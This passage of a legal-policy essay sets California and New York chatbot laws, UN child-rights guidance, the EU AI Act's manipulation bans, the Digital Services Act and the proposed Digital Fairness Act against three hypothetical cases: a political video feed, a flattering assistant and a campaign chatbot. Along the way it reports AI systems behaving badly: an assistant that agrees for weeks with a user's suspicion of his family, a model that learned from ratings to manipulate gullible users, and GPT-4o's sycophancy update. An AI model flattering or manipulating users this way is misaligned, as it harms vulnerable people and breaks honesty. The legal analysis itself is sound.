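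On the German court's approach, legislators can act on weak evidence when children may die, but they should also collect better evidence and revisit the rules. California has made this harder than necessary. Earlier versions of the bill, as summarized by CalMatters (2026), required the attorney general to issue an annual public report on the audits. The enacted law drops this requirement. The attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential. The time limits also look less strict when compared with average use, which is 93 minutes a day according to figures repeated by Bay City News. A two-hour limit would not affect a child who used chatbots for that long.

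### The three test cases at age 14

Suppose that the user in the feed case is 14. Her statement that she likes the angry clips carries less weight than an adult's would. The UN committee's guidance would prohibit the company from profiling her to sell advertising, which removes much of its reason for learning what keeps her watching. She still has a right to political information and to her own opinions, so the guidance does not entitle her to a feed without politics. The company should be judged by whether the feed leaves her able to find other subjects and views. If six months of viewing have left her with a single angry perspective, the company has failed her even though every clip was lawful.

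American law addresses her case by regulating design. Lecher reports that another of California's 2026 laws requires social media companies to either stop offering "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or keep those users out. This could reduce how long she watches, but it would not change which clips the feed shows her. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the broad definition amounts to a ban on social media for under-16s, which would cut them off from essential information. If companies do respond by excluding everyone under 16, the law will protect her from the feed but take away the access that the UN committee also wants her to have.

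The assistant case is the strongest of the three. A 14-year-old boy suspects that his family is against him, and the assistant agrees with him for weeks. New York's law bans sycophancy, using personal details from earlier sessions, and encouraging isolation, so the assistant would probably break it in more than one way. California's ban on excessive praise fits less well, because agreeing with a boy's suspicion is not exactly praising him. The assistant's developer would have a stronger duty under the risk assessment, because testing with a simulated teenager who has the same suspicion would reveal the problem before release.

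But the boy may be right, because some parents do mistreat their children, and an assistant that always reassured him could keep him in danger. California's law expressly permits age-appropriate information about abuse and neglect, and the UN committee wants children to be able to reach counselling services without their parents' consent. So the assistant should neither confirm a plot nor dismiss it. It could ask what happened and suggest that he talk to a teacher, another relative or a helpline, which would also help him depend less on the assistant.

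In the campaign case, a 14-year-old can't vote yet, but the chatbot may shape how she votes later. The UN committee mentions political motives for promoting particular views, and wants children to be able to find information independent of political interests. A chatbot with an unnamed sponsor does badly by this standard even if its facts are mostly accurate. If it named its sponsor and explained the other side's case, it would be much closer to a good civics lesson. California's companion laws would probably not apply, because a ten-minute argument about an election does not sustain a relationship. New York's would probably apply, and would stop the chatbot from presenting its case as a personal opinion or an emotional appeal, but not from giving a one-sided selection of facts.

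### Can adults have similar protection?

Applying the whole standard to adults would be wrong. The state may name a goal for a child's development because she needs help to reach independence. An adult is entitled to reject other people's idea of a well-developed personality, and a government that enforced one could punish people for unpopular religions or politics, as the court in the Braibanti trial punished a man for an unpopular private life.

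However, the three parts of the German right do not all depend equally on such a goal. To set minimum standards, the state needs a view of what children should become able to do. The defence against interference protects what a pupil already has, namely the lessons she was getting before the state took them away. An adult likewise already has friends, sources of information and ways of checking what she hears. A law could forbid a company to profit from weakening these without deciding what she should do with them. The German court did not go this far, and a court or parliament would have to extend the defence to adults and to interference by private companies.

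The rules on companion chatbots can be divided the same way. Parental controls, fixed time limits and bans on romance make sense only if the user is immature. An adult may decide to spend three hours talking to a chatbot, or to have a romance with one. But it is wrong to tell users of any age that a chatbot is human, to ask them for money to keep its affection, to discourage them from taking breaks or to encourage them to hide its use from their families. A law could ban this conduct for everyone, and neither a company nor a judge would have to assess a particular user's competence.

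Flattery and memory are harder to regulate because many adults want them, so a default would work better than a ban. The assistant could start with a plain manner and with long-term memory and notifications off. Adults could change these settings themselves, but a child would need a parent to change them. The company would then have to persuade people to change the settings, and a law would need to limit how often it could ask. Defaults would do little for the man in the assistant case, who would probably change them. A ban on encouraging him to cut himself off from his family would still apply, but an assistant that only agreed with his suspicions might not break it.

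Existing laws extend some of the children's rules to adults, but clumsily. Adam's Law allows a company to skip age checks if it gives every user the children's protections. An adult would then have a two-hour daily limit until the company actually knew that she was not a child. New York requires a company to check that a user is an adult before it offers the banned features, so adults who refuse the check also get the restricted version. In both states, an adult who values her privacy may get the children's version of a chatbot, while one who proves her age loses nearly all the protection. Basic conduct rules that protected all users would make it less important whether a person is over 18. They would do little for the woman in the feed case or the voter in the campaign case, because neither has a relationship with the system influencing her.

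## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union already has a conduct rule that protects users of every age. Article 5 of its AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, prohibits a few uses of AI. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator.

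The Act leaves most of the terms in these bans undefined. The fullest official explanation is *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the bans mean, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

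### The elements of the two bans

| Element | Point (a): manipulation | Point (b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Material distortion, as an aim or an effect | The same |
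| Effect on judgement | Appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken | No requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

An authority must establish every element that applies, and plausible causal links from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

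The first element covers both the company that develops a system and the one that deploys it. It also lets an authority act before anyone is harmed, because releasing a prohibited system is itself a breach.

### Subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques

The European Commission reads "subliminal technique" more broadly than the traditional example of text that flashes past too quickly to notice. A technique can count if a person remains unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on her decisions or on how she forms values and opinions. Taken literally, this could cover an ordinary feed, because a viewer who sees every clip may still not notice how six months of them affect her opinions. However, most of the Commission's examples involve things people can't consciously perceive, such as hidden images or masked sounds.

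Purposefully manipulative techniques are those that designers intend to undermine free choice, or that objectively aim to do so, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. According to *Recital 29*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains these bans, a person may know about the attempt and still be unable to resist it. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. According to the guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn it more reward when developers train it on human feedback. This closely matches the model that learned from simulated users' ratings to give harmful encouragement to the most gullible users.

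Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. Here too, a system can break the rule even if no one at the company meant to deceive anyone.

The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It treats a chatbot's invented facts similarly if the provider has warned users and the system isn't meant for sensitive areas such as health or elections. The exception gives developers a good reason to test for flattery, though it is a little odd, because flattery affects a user in the same way whether or not the developer tested for it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so it would have found it hard to rely on this exception.

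### Distorted behaviour and impaired decisions

Under both bans, the effect on behaviour must be substantial. Under point (a), it must also come from "appreciably" impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Hardly anyone who opens a video app knows how it might affect their behaviour, so an authority must rely heavily on the word "appreciably" to separate manipulation from ordinary ignorance.

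The usual benchmark is an average member of the group the system affects. The Commission takes this from consumer law, where the "average consumer" is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. An authority has to show that the technique is likely to impair such a person's decisions, but need not prove that it already has. If a system tailors its influence to each user, the authority can consider a particular person instead.

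Point (b) does not require impaired judgement, because the Commission assumes that the people this point protects are already less able to defend themselves. One of the Commission's examples is a game that uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to keep children playing compulsively. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific social or economic situation, but loneliness and grievances can't, because anyone may experience them. Exploiting loneliness or grievances could still violate point (a).

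### Significant harm

The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Authorities consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Recital 29 includes harm that builds up over time, and the provider need not have intended the harm. But a provider isn't responsible for harm that results from outside events it could not foresee or guard against, such as a user's depression after an event in their private life.

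The meaning of "reasonably likely" is less clear for a product with many users. As with the delusions in the earlier example, harm to any one user may be unlikely while harm to someone among millions is practically certain. The European Commission seems to favour considering all users together. In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot that encourages extreme exercise breaches the ban if "certain users" can be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious injury. If the Court of Justice agrees, statistics about groups of users could be enough to show that harm is reasonably likely.

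The harm requirement also limits how far the ban protects autonomy, its stated purpose, because an AI system can bypass someone's judgement without breaking Article 5 if it is unlikely to cause serious harm. For example, the Commission says the ban does not cover a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking, because the users benefit. It also says that a companion app risks breaking the ban if it makes people emotionally dependent and creates a risk of suicidal behaviour, while an equally human-like and engaging app that is unlikely to cause serious harm does not.

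### What counts as lawful persuasion

The European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of a person's ability to weigh what she hears. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Consent can make an unusual method acceptable, so a language course could use subliminal techniques if it told learners about them and they agreed. Compliance with other laws, such as the GDPR, also suggests that a system is persuading rather than manipulating. Ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative.

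The Commission adds that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both. This distinction is less helpful, since an honest appeal for a charity also costs the donor money. In another example, the Commission treats personalised recommendations as persuasion if they rest on "transparent algorithms and user preferences and controls". But a feed that has changed a user's preferences would also be following them, so this example doesn't settle whether such a feed is manipulative.

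### The proposal to cover preferences

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) criticised an earlier draft of the Act for protecting behaviour but not preferences. If a system distorts someone's preferences, she may not behave harmfully until much later, and anyone applying the ban might miss the connection. The paper proposed that the Act expressly prohibit AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort people's preferences.

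The final text still refers only to behaviour, but the Commission's guidelines also cover effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, and allow for harm that takes time to appear. A change in taste also usually shows in behaviour eventually, as it did when the woman in the feed case began watching different clips. A slow change like hers falls outside the ban mainly because it doesn't cause significant harm, so adding the word "preferences" would make little difference to her unless lawmakers also relaxed the harm requirement.

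If they did relax it, the ban might be unworkable. Franklin and colleagues define preferences to include any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something. A music service that leads a listener to Bach changes her preferences in this sense, and an authority would have to decide whether it had "distorted" them, which would require knowing what she would otherwise have liked. This is close to the vagueness problem that ended Italy's crime of *plagio*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* similarly describes the existing guidelines' reference to how people form values and opinions as "highly subjective" and potentially difficult to apply.

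Franklin and colleagues partly answer this in their interpretation of "purposefully manipulative". They would look for incentive, intent and covertness. A system has an incentive if changing the person increases its reward during training. They judge intent from the system's behaviour, by whether it had other actions available, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will cause it, and gains from it. Covertness is how far the person is unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change her.

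An investigator could examine all of these without knowing anyone's true preferences. In the ten-session example, the feed that plans ahead has the incentive and probably the intent, while the short-sighted one has neither. A ban written in these terms would be workable, but it would miss cases where tastes drift though the system has no such incentive.

### Is the average user too rational?

Another criticism is that the "average consumer" is more attentive than real people are. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends changing the definition to reflect every consumer's potential vulnerability online. The existing standard is somewhat more realistic than it sounds, because the Court of Justice held in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. But an authority that looks only at average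 users could overlook serious harm to a few, such as the 2 percent of simulated users whom one model learned to manipulate.

A common reply is that personalisation can increase people's autonomy. People may find what they want more easily in a feed tailored to their interests, and a regulator who assumes that everyone is vulnerable may choose for adults. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, makes a related objection to rules on "addictive design". It argues that the European Commission has no clinical evidence that the features in question cause addiction, and that a definition based on excessive use could include books and television (ITIF, 2026).

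ITIF has a stake in this argument, but part of it is right, since spending a long time on something doesn't show manipulation. The comparison with books is weaker, because a novelist can't watch each reader's reactions and rewrite the next chapter to keep her reading. Personalisation helps a person get what she wants, but that is a poor defence when the dispute is about whether the system changed her wants for its own gain.

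### What the Digital Services Act adds for feeds

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on online services, doesn't require proof that a feed harmed a particular user. These are the most relevant articles:

- **Article 25** bars online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It leaves out practices that consumer or data protection law already covers.
- **Article 27** requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommenders use, and any options users have to change them.
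- **Articles 34 and 35** require very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce systemic risks from their design and algorithms. These include risks to mental health and elections.
- **Article 38** requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

Article 38 would let the woman in the feed case turn off personalisation, but perhaps too late, since turning off X's algorithm hardly changed people's political views. Article 25 mainly concerns buttons, menus and similar features, so it is poorly suited to governing which clips the feed shows. Articles 34 and 35 are more promising because they require the platform to look for the problem before any user complains.

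The European Commission is testing these duties against TikTok. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the DSA. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports that the Commission thought features such as infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The Commission announced further preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July, as Isola (2026) recounts in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

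On 6 November the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to adequately assess and reduce the risks of what its feed recommends. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed shows, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Even pressing "Not interested" under a video about weight loss may not stop similar ones, according to Loupia (2026) in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes »*. Officials called the finding the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender, Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.

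These findings are still preliminary, as they were in mid-November when Dittmer (2026) argued in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that Europe needs binding design rules. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond, and faces a fine of up to 6 percent of global turnover if the Commission confirms a breach.

The November finding is closer to the feed case than Article 5 is. It concerns repeated exposure to videos that may damage people's mental health, so the Commission doesn't have to show that TikTok trained its system to gain from changing users. But if a feed moved users towards angry politics, the Commission would have to show a different risk, perhaps to public debate or elections, and the experiments on real feeds have so far found only small changes in opinion.

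### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, has taken a position on it. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would bar all businesses that deal with consumers online, including those the Digital Services Act doesn't cover, from using deceptive or manipulative interfaces. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for some cross-border breaches. The rules would apply a year after the Act entered into force.

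Two of the Digital Fairness Act's definitions would help people like those in the test cases. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a decision that a company can unfairly influence. The woman in the feed case would therefore not need to have bought anything. They also note that vulnerability could come from personal circumstances as well as age or disability. This might cover a man in distress who would not qualify under Article 5(1)(b).

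The proposal would also let users switch off addictive features, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). BEUC had wanted companies to switch them off by default. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the digital rights group EDRi, complains that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. This is a serious weakness for people whose tastes have already changed, because someone who likes the clips she is shown has little reason to look for the switch.

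Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that "addictive design" had never before appeared in the operative part of an EU legislative text. It also appears in the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September. For chatbots that minors can use, the KIDS Act would restrict simulated relationships that are likely to create emotional dependence, according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*

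### Who enforces Article 5

National authorities enforce the two bans. Member states had to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025, when the Act's provisions on fines also took effect. An authority can investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint. If a case affects several countries, the European Commission can decide whether the system is prohibited. It is unclear whether any authority has yet fined a company under Article 5.

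The complaints procedure is useful because anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, not only the victim. The man in the assistant case would probably never do so, but his sister could.

### The test cases, element by element

This is how the cases fare under point (a):

| Element | Feed case | Assistant case | Campaign case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
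| Prohibited technique | Arguable | Probably | Arguable |
| Distorted behaviour and impaired decision | Arguable | Probably, if he acts on the belief | Doubtful |
| Significant harm | No | Yes, if serious illness or a similar harm is likely | No |
| Causal link | No significant harm to link | Disputed | No significant harm to link |

In the feed case, the woman doesn't know how the feed is affecting her opinions, which fits the Commission's broad reading of "subliminal". If the company trained the feed to plan ahead, the feed may also count as purposefully manipulative. She might not have chosen six months of political clips if she had known where the feed was leading. But a new taste for angry politics is not a significant harm, so the claim fails. It would have a better chance if she developed serious anxiety and an authority could connect it to the feed. Point (b) doesn't help, because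 nothing suggests that the feed exploited her age, a disability or hardship.

The assistant case is the strongest. Training on approval rewarded the assistant for agreeing, and for weeks it confirmed the man's belief without good evidence. If he cuts off his family as a result, the assistant has changed his behaviour as well as his belief. The developer could argue that the flattery was incidental, but only if it had taken appropriate measures against a risk that companies now know about. It would also argue that he was already suspicious, so an authority would need evidence that the assistant made his suspicion worse. Serious harm must also be likely, and a few weeks of mistaken annoyance with relatives would not be enough.

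If he has a long-term mental illness, point (b) may also apply. The authority would then have to show that the assistant exploited a vulnerability due to his illness, but not that it impaired his ability to decide. Ordinary loneliness or resentment of his family would not count as such a vulnerability.

In the campaign case, the hidden sponsor counts against the chatbot because the Commission expects lawful persuasion to be open about its aims. Using mostly accurate facts doesn't fully protect the sponsor either, since the Court of Justice has held that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it badly. But the voter heard real arguments and could weigh them, and changing her vote is not a physical, psychological or financial harm. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm.

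The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising is better suited to this case. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor, whether or not anyone is harmed. If a paid conversation with a chatbot counts as an advertisement, the sponsor would have had to identify itself to the voter.
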